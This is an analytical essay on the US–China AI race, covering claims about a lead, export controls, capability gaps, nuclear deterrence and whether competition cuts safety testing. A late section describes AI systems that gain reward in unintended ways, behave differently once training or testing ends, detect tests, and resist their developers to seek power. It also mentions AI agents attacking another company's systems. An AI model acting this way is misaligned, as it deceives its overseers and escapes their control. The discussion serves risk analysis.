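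Dario Amodei makes a more detailed case for keeping democracies ahead in AI. As Transformer describes his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he wanted a group of democracies to scale up AI quickly while keeping the necessary chips from their rivals. Countries that moved towards democracy would share in the economic benefits, and the others would face a superior military. In a January 2025 passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he argued that a tie would not be good enough. Even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, might then take "a commanding lead". In "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026), Amodei warned that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and that its government had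 the clearest path to a totalitarian state run with AI.

If China would win with equal AI because it has more factories, America needs an AI lead large enough to offset that. Amodei does not say how large, so it is hard to know when America would be far enough ahead to slow down.

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) begins by announcing a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, but this is closer to Andreessen's race than to Aschenbrenner's. The lasting gain it predicts is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Customers who have built on one company's chips and models may be slow to switch, so this kind of lead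 could last for years. Such a lead would be valuable, but a country can recover from losing customers, so the prospect of gaining it is a weak reason to accept a serious risk of disaster.

### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a lead partly so that it would have room to slow down at a dangerous moment. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the moment had come. He proposed that AI companies coordinate to improve their models more slowly, and thought they could do so without giving up the American lead.

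President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins was a response to this essay, according to Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government regulated AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that on 15 September he told journalists a moratorium was impossible "because then we will lose our edge to China", which he said would endanger every American family. He added that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to.

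Johnson's conclusion follows if America stops and China does not, but he did not discuss a moratorium that both countries observed. He rejected a transnational agency for AI, although he expected Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another" when they met later that month. His remark about companies is harder to reconcile with his argument, because a voluntary slowdown by every leading American laboratory would reduce America's lead as much as a compulsory one. He seems to have objected more to the government ordering a delay than to the delay itself.

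Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a milder position. He said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Someone who holds this view can accept any safety rule that keeps America ahead, but has to say how much a rule would reduce the lead.

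Leavy defends Trump by arguing that there are two ways to win the race and that Amodei's plan would harm both. One is to reach superintelligence first. The other is to release the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and change) on which everyone else builds. Amodei wants inspections before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Leavy notes that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. This is a good objection if the race is for users, but it also implies that America could win that race only by giving up the ability to recall a dangerous model.

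A lead makes a country safer only if its government is willing to use some of it to slow down. In September 2026 the United States was ahead, and the head of one of its leading AI companies was asking for slower development for the sake of safety. The president and the Speaker treated the lead as a reason to refuse. They did not say how long a lead would have to be before the country could slow down, though they could reply that America's was much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner had in mind, and too short to give any of it up.

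### What advocates ask for

The most common request is for lighter regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes this and many similar remarks by officials and companies. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it. A trade group's leader called the ban "important in the race against China", according to Lawfare. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned on a website funded by Andreessen's firm that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

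The argument that regulation would put America behind China predates the advanced AI it is now used to protect. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* finds the same argument in campaigns against a federal data protection law and against antitrust bills in 2022. China is also sometimes cited as a warning against too many rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings, quotes the head of an AI company who cautioned senators against adopting regulations like China's. Both complaints could be partly true, since China is strict about political speech and has been permissive about surveillance. But if China's example counts against regulation whether or not China regulates,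 it adds little to the argument.

Companies and advisers also ask for public money. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited China's progress in calling for the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Manhattan Project that the review commission proposed would have gone further.

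Data centres need electricity and permits, and a review that takes years delays construction. The Action Plan proposes exempting more data centres from full environmental review and opening federal land to them. Anthropic warned the administration that American developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough energy.

OpenAI applied the national security argument to copyright in March 2025, when it told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American companies could not. Its submission mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every proposal.

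Even someone who accepts that America must stay ahead has to judge each policy request separately. Suppose a testing law would delay American models by a month, and that this would lower America's chance of leading by one percentage point. The law would still be worth having if it lowered the chance of a disaster as bad as failing to lead by more than one point. Advocates of racing rarely estimate either number. They usually say that a rule would help China, which could be true whether it delayed American models by a day or by five years.

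### Slowing the rival

These policies are meant to speed America up, but the same premises can support slowing China down. Suppose America is four years from superintelligence and China is four and a half. America could double its lead to a year by skipping six months of testing, or by delaying China six months and keeping all the testing. If it delayed China, it could instead spend the extra six months on more safety work and still finish half a year ahead.

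Slowing the rival is therefore attractive to people who fear both China and AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that fear of AI is a reason to slow down together, while fear of China is a reason to speed up alone, and that many important figures in the debate hold both fears anyway. Chip controls make this combination less contradictory. Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace at home and, as Qi reports, for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

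The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how the controls spread from hardware to AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for the first time. The controls covered the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew that framework a few months later, but in 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The order denied the models to China, but it also stopped an American company from selling to the rest of the world without permission, which is hard to reconcile with the government's aim of having the world run on American technology.

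Officials who agree that America must win the AI race disagree about selling chips to China because they disagree about what counts as winning. If the first country to build superintelligence wins, every chip sold to China helps China compete. In June 2026 Feith, of the Hudson Institute, told the Senate that computing power was China's main bottleneck. He cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, compared with about 6.9 million on the American side. Anthropic likewise argues that America mainly needs to avoid squandering its advantage.

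If the winner is the country whose technology everyone uses, selling chips to China can be a way of winning. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. In December 2025 Trump approved exports of some advanced chips, and a rule the next month let officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming they should be denied. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that strict controls make sense if superintelligence is near, but otherwise mostly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. It cited a plateau in AI progress as evidence that superintelligence was not near, but the rapid advances of 2026 have refuted that claim. The conditional argument still seems right, and it now favours strict controls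 more than it did in February.

Controls also have to work, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they will largely fail to buy America time, and not only because of smuggling. They also harm diplomacy. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running". A Chinese official who believes this will distrust American proposals for joint restraint. The six months in the example are worth less if the delay convinces China that it has to race.

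### Can an interested speaker be right?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules now to win the race and fix any problems later. He argues that the belief depends on three premises: that a short period of faster development produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows development enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

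His best evidence concerns the first premise. On a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment. The gap was still small, at 2.7 per cent, in the 2026 edition of the same Stanford index. These figures are good evidence against a lasting lead in chatbots but weaker evidence against one in superintelligence, because AI that speeds up its own development could make a small gap grow. Fast catching up would also help America if it fell behind, so a delay for safety would do it less harm than race arguments imply.

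On the second premise, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he draws on studies of environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is a good reply to the claim that regulating always means losing the race, but it does not show that a particular AI rule would have a small effect.

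Abiri finds a milder version of the same reasoning in China. In 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept its political controls on what they produce. Xi has told officials since 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. China's leaders therefore also use the language of competition, though this does not establish whether they are racing to AGI in particular.

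"When the chips are down" (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and two colleagues, examines who gains from the race argument. It traces how technology companies have used the race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, which draws on the paper, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI by warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that called for a Manhattan Project in the US, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

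Defenders can fairly reply that someone with a financial interest may still be right. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. Its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research centres that shaped Biden's chip controls, so dismissing everyone with a financial connection would leave very few people to listen to.

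A company's interest in the outcome reduces how much anyone should learn from its warning alone. Suppose the company has a 95 per cent chance of warning that China is racing if it is, and an 80 per cent chance if it is not. Someone who thought a race was 50 per cent likely should raise that only to about 54 per cent after hearing the warning. The same reasoning doesn't apply to evidence the company provides, such as a satellite photograph of a data centre, which shows the same thing whoever pays for it.

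AI companies' interests conflict over chip exports. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, says that America wins by withholding it. Each company has a commercial reason to believe what it says. Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before joining Anthropic, told senators that the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough to protect America's lead. His criticism carries a little more weight than a boast would have because he had served in that administration, though the policy he recommended also suits his new employer.

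## Are the United States and China racing, and what would the winner gain?

The Chinese government's plans, Chinese companies' spending and access to chips, and their models' test results are better evidence about China than warnings from companies with a stake in the matter, which are weak evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the race to AGI began as a story told mostly in America, when there was little sign that China had joined in. Chinese developers now plainly compete with American ones to make the best models, but it is much less clear that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate everyone else.

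### What China is trying to do

China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "AI Plus" guidelines that aim for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. That October the Communist Party published its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which call on China to lead in industrial applications of AI and to take "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. Neither document sets a date for AGI. These plans look like RAND's diffusion marathon, but a government planning a secret sprint would be unlikely to announce it, and Chinese leaders may have changed their minds since 2025.

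Some Chinese developers aim to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was his company's goal, and that its problem was the American ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point and said the ultimate aim was superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba rents out computing power, so Wu has a commercial reason to tell customers that enormous AI systems are coming. Earlier that year, Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year.

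*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading developers with a changing group of dozens in China. China's progress therefore wouldn't stop if one company failed, but dozens of rival companies look more like an ordinary industry than a Manhattan Project. Many of them also let anyone download their best models, which is hard to reconcile with a national plan to own AGI alone. The government might end this if China took the lead, since giving models away helps a follower win customers but makes it harder for a leader to stay ahead.

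The Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. The next month, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Both descriptions can be true, because a government can want its companies to build excellent models without racing to superintelligence. Signs that China had begun to do so would include a single project taking most of its best chips, leading researchers disappearing from public view, and an end to open releases.

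### How far apart are the models?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI swung widely during 2026. In April the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's newest model and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which overtook Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month, in a popular ranking of models' text answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed.

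A week after the launch, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models on harder tasks. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers also asked models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. These tests cover only hacking, but hacking matters more to a military race than conversational skill does.

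Other measurements disagreed too. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that, by the British institute's measure, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's analysts put the overall gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent.

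The gap then widened. By 8 December, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), American companies held all of the top ten places in an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47. That gap of 18 points was up from 4 in January. Chinese models had also largely lost their price advantage. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 42 and cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and cost $1.01.

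Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. If one model answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly and another answers 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, even though the second makes twice as many mistakes. A harder test can separate the same two models by much more. Artificial Analysis had recently given more weight to complex tasks for AI agents and to unpublished questions, which developers cannot train their models to answer. But the new test is only part of the explanation, because the gap also widened from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

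*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers, lets developers catch up cheaply, but it is a poor way to overtake because the follower needs a better model to learn from. If Chinese developers rely on it heavily, an American slowdown would slow them too.

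The gap in computing power is far larger than the gap in test scores. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. DeepSeek has so far stayed within months of the frontier despite this. That may become harder once AI does much of the research, because a laboratory with 36 times the computing power can run many more automated researchers. China's shortage of chips also limits its ability to race, even if its leaders secretly wanted to.

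### Could the story make itself true?

American talk of a race could give China a reason to join one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines whether China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if America alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. A leader who expects this might accept enormous risks to prevent it, even if the expectation comes from American rhetoric promoting a race.

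In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was taking place, partly by encouraging people to cut corners on safety.

China's chip policy is the best case for checking whether there is such an effect, and the evidence is mixed. The Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American controls, so it did not need an American threat to want its own chips. In May 2024 it added a third round worth 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. The controls probably strengthened an existing effort.

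There is less evidence that American talk has persuaded China to race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest this may be partly because leaders with no experience of superintelligence dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief would weaken as AI improved. Whether Chinese leaders should then be afraid, and whether American leaders should fear them, depends on what the winner could do with a lead.

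### From automated research to military power

The argument that a lead would be decisive begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, then help design better chips, and eventually help build more of them. The leading country would then have a vast number of superintelligent researchers, because it could make as many copies of the software as its chips can run. It would use them to design weapons, build those weapons, and force its rivals to submit.

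AI models have begun to lead some research and development in the laboratories. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models has risen from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

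If AI makes military research ten times faster and America gets there a year before China, American laboratories will have done ten ordinary years' work by the time Chinese research speeds up. China will still be only a year behind, but the weapons America is designing may be a decade more advanced. This is the reasoning behind Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War.

*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, considers a possible "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every enemy system. It quotes a comparison between a country that alone has superintelligence and the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. But better weapons were only part of the reason Hernán Cortés won. Tens of thousands of local allies helped him take the Aztec capital, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. The Aztecs also had no way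 to destroy Spanish cities.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks a country without AGI could still deter one that had it. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not stopped North Korea from building its own.

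Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where strength usually decides. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the result. AGI could make a country far richer and give it swarms of excellent drones, but invading a rival that could destroy several of its cities would still be dangerous.

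To escape this danger, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they were fired or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden weapons and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the leader destroys all 100 only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even at 99.9 per cent per weapon, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. Nobody could rehearse such an attack at full scale, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate the odds.

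The chances might not be independent, since one cyberattack on a rival's command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that the damage would probably be temporary and that countries can disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly. The rival could also add decoys, or keep missile submarines in large lakes where enemy vessels could not follow. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the leading country's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. Some of these measures would themselves be frightening, and Fearon accepts that a scramble to restore deterrence could be costly and dangerous.

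Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't necessarily improbable just because it is hard to imagine. People debating whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas debating how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, and Aschenbrenner could use it to argue for racing. But Fearon has a good answer, which is that if AGI could do anything, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

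Fearon allows that AGI could still bring smaller victories. Better targeting might help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of an invasion, before the defenders had adapted. A country that could detect all of its enemy's hacks and disable the enemy's command and communications systems could also gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while, though he does not know whether this is realistic. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders on the whole, because attackers must cross open ground, where better sensors can find them, but he thinks how quickly each side adapts could matter in both scenarios.

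Nuclear weapons also don't prevent economic decline. They have kept the Kim family in power, but they have not made North Korea rich or influential. If Chinese or American leaders fear losing their country's place as a great power more than they fear invasion, a secure nuclear force will only partly reassure them. That loss would be serious, but the country could try to recover, and it would not be at another country's mercy in the meantime.

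### Copying the designs and building the weapons

Rendall and colleagues cite critics of the decisive-lead argument who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Model weights are computer files, and a spy who copied them would get the trained model without paying for the training. The thief would still need chips to run the model in large numbers, so China's shortage of chips gives America some protection even if secrecy fails.

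The leader also has to build what its AI designs. Fearon points out that even with the factories in place, an army still has to learn how to use a new weapon. The F-35 fighter took nearly fourteen years to go from the main contract in 2001 to the first squadron ready for combat. But governments can move faster in an emergency, as Ukraine did when it made well over a million drones in 2024.

Slow production delays both sides, so it does not remove a lead by itself. Suppose America finishes designing a weapon today and needs three years to build it, while China is a year behind in research and builds at the same speed. America has the weapon after 36 months and China after 48. But if China steals the design after six months, it has the weapon after 42 months. If its larger industrial base also lets it build in two years, it has the weapon after 30 months, six months before America. Longer production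 times allow more time for theft and make industrial capacity more important.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but companies will still have to spend years testing them on patients. They think institutions can reduce such delays, so a country might gain more from reforming how it tests and buys products than from having a slightly better model.

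They also question the argument's first step, that AI can automate AI research. In their view, most of the evidence for it comes from tasks with answers that are easy to check. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. It is reasonable to doubt a full intelligence explosion on these grounds, but risky to rely on that doubt, because Claude is doing a growing share of the work at Anthropic. Their point about organisations applies more strongly to armies than to AI laboratories, which can start using a new model on the day they finish it.

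### What makes a small lead matter?

Astral Codex Ten argues that the races for cars and computers had no lasting winner. Karl Benz and Henry Ford grew rich, but Toyota and Tesla later became just as important. Governments don't set car policy out of fear that a rival's better family cars will put their armies at a disadvantage. By the same reasoning, a country two years behind in AI would have somewhat worse AI, and it could usually steal or copy what it lacked. The exception is a takeoff so fast that a country six months ahead would develop fusion power and starships almost overnight.

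Research on earlier technologies with many uses supports the ordinary case. In "Engines of Power" (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe study how electricity changed warfare. They argue that such technologies affect military power broadly but late, and largely by making the civilian economy more productive, so armies backed by strong civilian industry benefit most. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

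The first country to build a weapon doesn't necessarily make the best use of it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the Japanese and American navies had done more to build their fleets around carriers. A small lead matters most when the technology improves itself, when rivals cannot copy it, and when its owner can use it before they respond. Electricity and aircraft carriers met none of these conditions for long.

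Aschenbrenner gives a figure for how long a decisive lead would have to be. The other lengths here are rough estimates of what each argument implies:

| Position | What the leader must do before rivals catch up | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| **Overnight takeoff** | Reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself | Months, or even days |
| **Aschenbrenner's forecast** | Complete decades of military research and build the results | One to three years |
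| **Easy theft and slow production** | Build and use new weapons before a rival can copy them | Several years |
| **Slow institutions** | Reorganise its industry and armed forces around AI | A decade or more |
| **Fearon's nuclear deterrence** | Remove every serious threat of nuclear retaliation | No likely lead is enough to conquer a well-prepared nuclear power |

America's lead of nine months or less would be decisive only if AI capabilities took off almost overnight. It could grow if America's advantage in chips lets its companies automate research well before Chinese companies do, so computing power is probably a better guide to the danger of a decisive lead than the latest chatbot rankings. Americans who fear a sudden Chinese victory should be reassured that China would first have to close the gap using far fewer chips, and then get far enough ahead to overcome a country with thousands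 of nuclear warheads.

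## Does racing make advanced AI more dangerous?

Competition makes caution more expensive for AI companies. If a company tests a finished model for two months instead of selling it immediately, it loses two months of sales, and the staff who run the tests cannot help build the next model. A monopolist would also lose those sales and that staff time, but its customers would still be waiting when the tests ended. A company with competitors may lose customers to them during the tests.

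Safety work can also take computing power. After its AI agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI introduced new monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing required at about 20 per cent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer that needed this much extra computing for all its work would be about a month behind where it would otherwise be (log₁₀ 1.2 ≈ 0.08 of a year). A month is a modest delay for a company with no close rival, but a company whose nearest rival is two weeks behind could lose first place.

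OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). How much danger racing adds depends on how much safety work developers give up and whether that work would have prevented harm.

### Overtaken, at war or out of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI or superintelligence creates three dangers: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI.

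A country can lose to a rival without racing itself, so the first danger, losing the race, counts against racing only if racing makes the rival try harder. Suppose that if America holds back, there is a 30 per cent chance that China races, and that if it does, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting to superintelligence first. China's overall chance of winning is then 18 per cent (0.3 × 0.6). If America races and China is certain to follow, America might cut China's chance of winning from 60 to 35 per cent and still be about twice as likely to lose as if it had held back. For someone who is sure that China will race anyway, racing lowers America's chance of losing from 60 to 35 per cent.

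The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Spies can't count AI capabilities the way they count planes and missiles, so two governments may each believe they would win. One may also enter a crisis without knowing the other has already hacked its weapons. A race would speed up military AI too, leaving leaders less time to decide, and a country falling behind might let a computer decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

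They also give reasons for doubt. AGI could help governments monitor arms agreements and avoid misjudging each other. It is also hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

The third danger, a new one, is that an AI system may pursue goals its developers did not intend. Developers train systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a system can learn to get the reward in unintended ways. It can also behave well during training for reasons that lead it to behave differently afterwards. More power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal might resist its developers even if harming them is not its goal. Recent models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, so passing a short test is weak evidence that a system is safe.

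A superintelligence that obeyed China would benefit China, though America might suffer. If either country built one it could not control, its own people would probably be among the first to suffer. Nuclear weapons, which Fearon thinks would protect the loser of a race from the winner, might not deter an AI that had no cities to lose.

Nobody knows how likely power-seeking AI is to emerge. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that it would do so by 2043. Racing adds to the danger only if time and care would reduce it. Haste matters little if AI is easy to control, since a hurried developer will probably manage it, or if control is impossible, since a slow developer will fail too. Racing does the most harm if control is difficult but possible, because another year of work could then determine whether a developer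 succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racers are betting that the problem is fairly easy, since they are leaving less time and labour to solve it.

Having more developers adds danger even if none of them is reckless. Suppose five companies each examine a dangerous design, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one builds it is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). This problem is called the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

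### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to look for dangers in new models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months and o3, a reasoning model, for days. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called this "reckless". The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

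This is the most direct evidence that competition has reduced testing, because people involved in the work named competition as the motive. But it all comes from one newspaper's reporting about one company, based on eight sources according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder also reported OpenAI's reply that automated testing let it strike a good balance. A computer can run a set of questions in an hour that would take people weeks, so a test lasting a few days is not necessarily thirty times worse than one lasting six months. But the testers complained that the work had become less thorough as well as shorter.

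OpenAI also promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Competition may have led it to withhold the computing power, since products and new models needed the same chips, but a company with no rivals might also have preferred to use them for something it could sell.

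### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in areas such as hacking before deploying it. For the more serious "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

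OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company still judged its Astra model under this framework in September 2026, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was already preparing a new version of the framework.

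Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, among those who responded. But the reasoning behind the exception is respectable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception, and explained that if another company had already created a serious danger, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. The same argument makes it rational to join a race that a rival has already entered.

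Several companies can make this argument at once, and the risks they add accumulate. Suppose a careless company's release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 to 5 per cent. Another company that loosens its rules might add half a percentage point, which looks small beside 5 per cent. But if five companies each add half a point, together they add 2.5 points, more than the original 1 per cent risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the careless company limits this less than it seems to, because it ties every company's minimum standard to that of the least careful company in the industry.

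These exceptions are evidence that developers expected competition to put pressure on their rules, but not that any developer has yielded to it. The duty to announce any change would make it harder to yield quietly.

### A race in a seminar room

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments and technology companies racing to build radically transformative AI. A specialist systematically questioned three senior facilitators about the patterns they had noticed in 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

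In the games, the companies usually raced. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time. When one side pulled ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Players found it hard to trust agreements to slow down, and deception was common. Over the years, the facilitators became much more worried about a war over AI. They concluded that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

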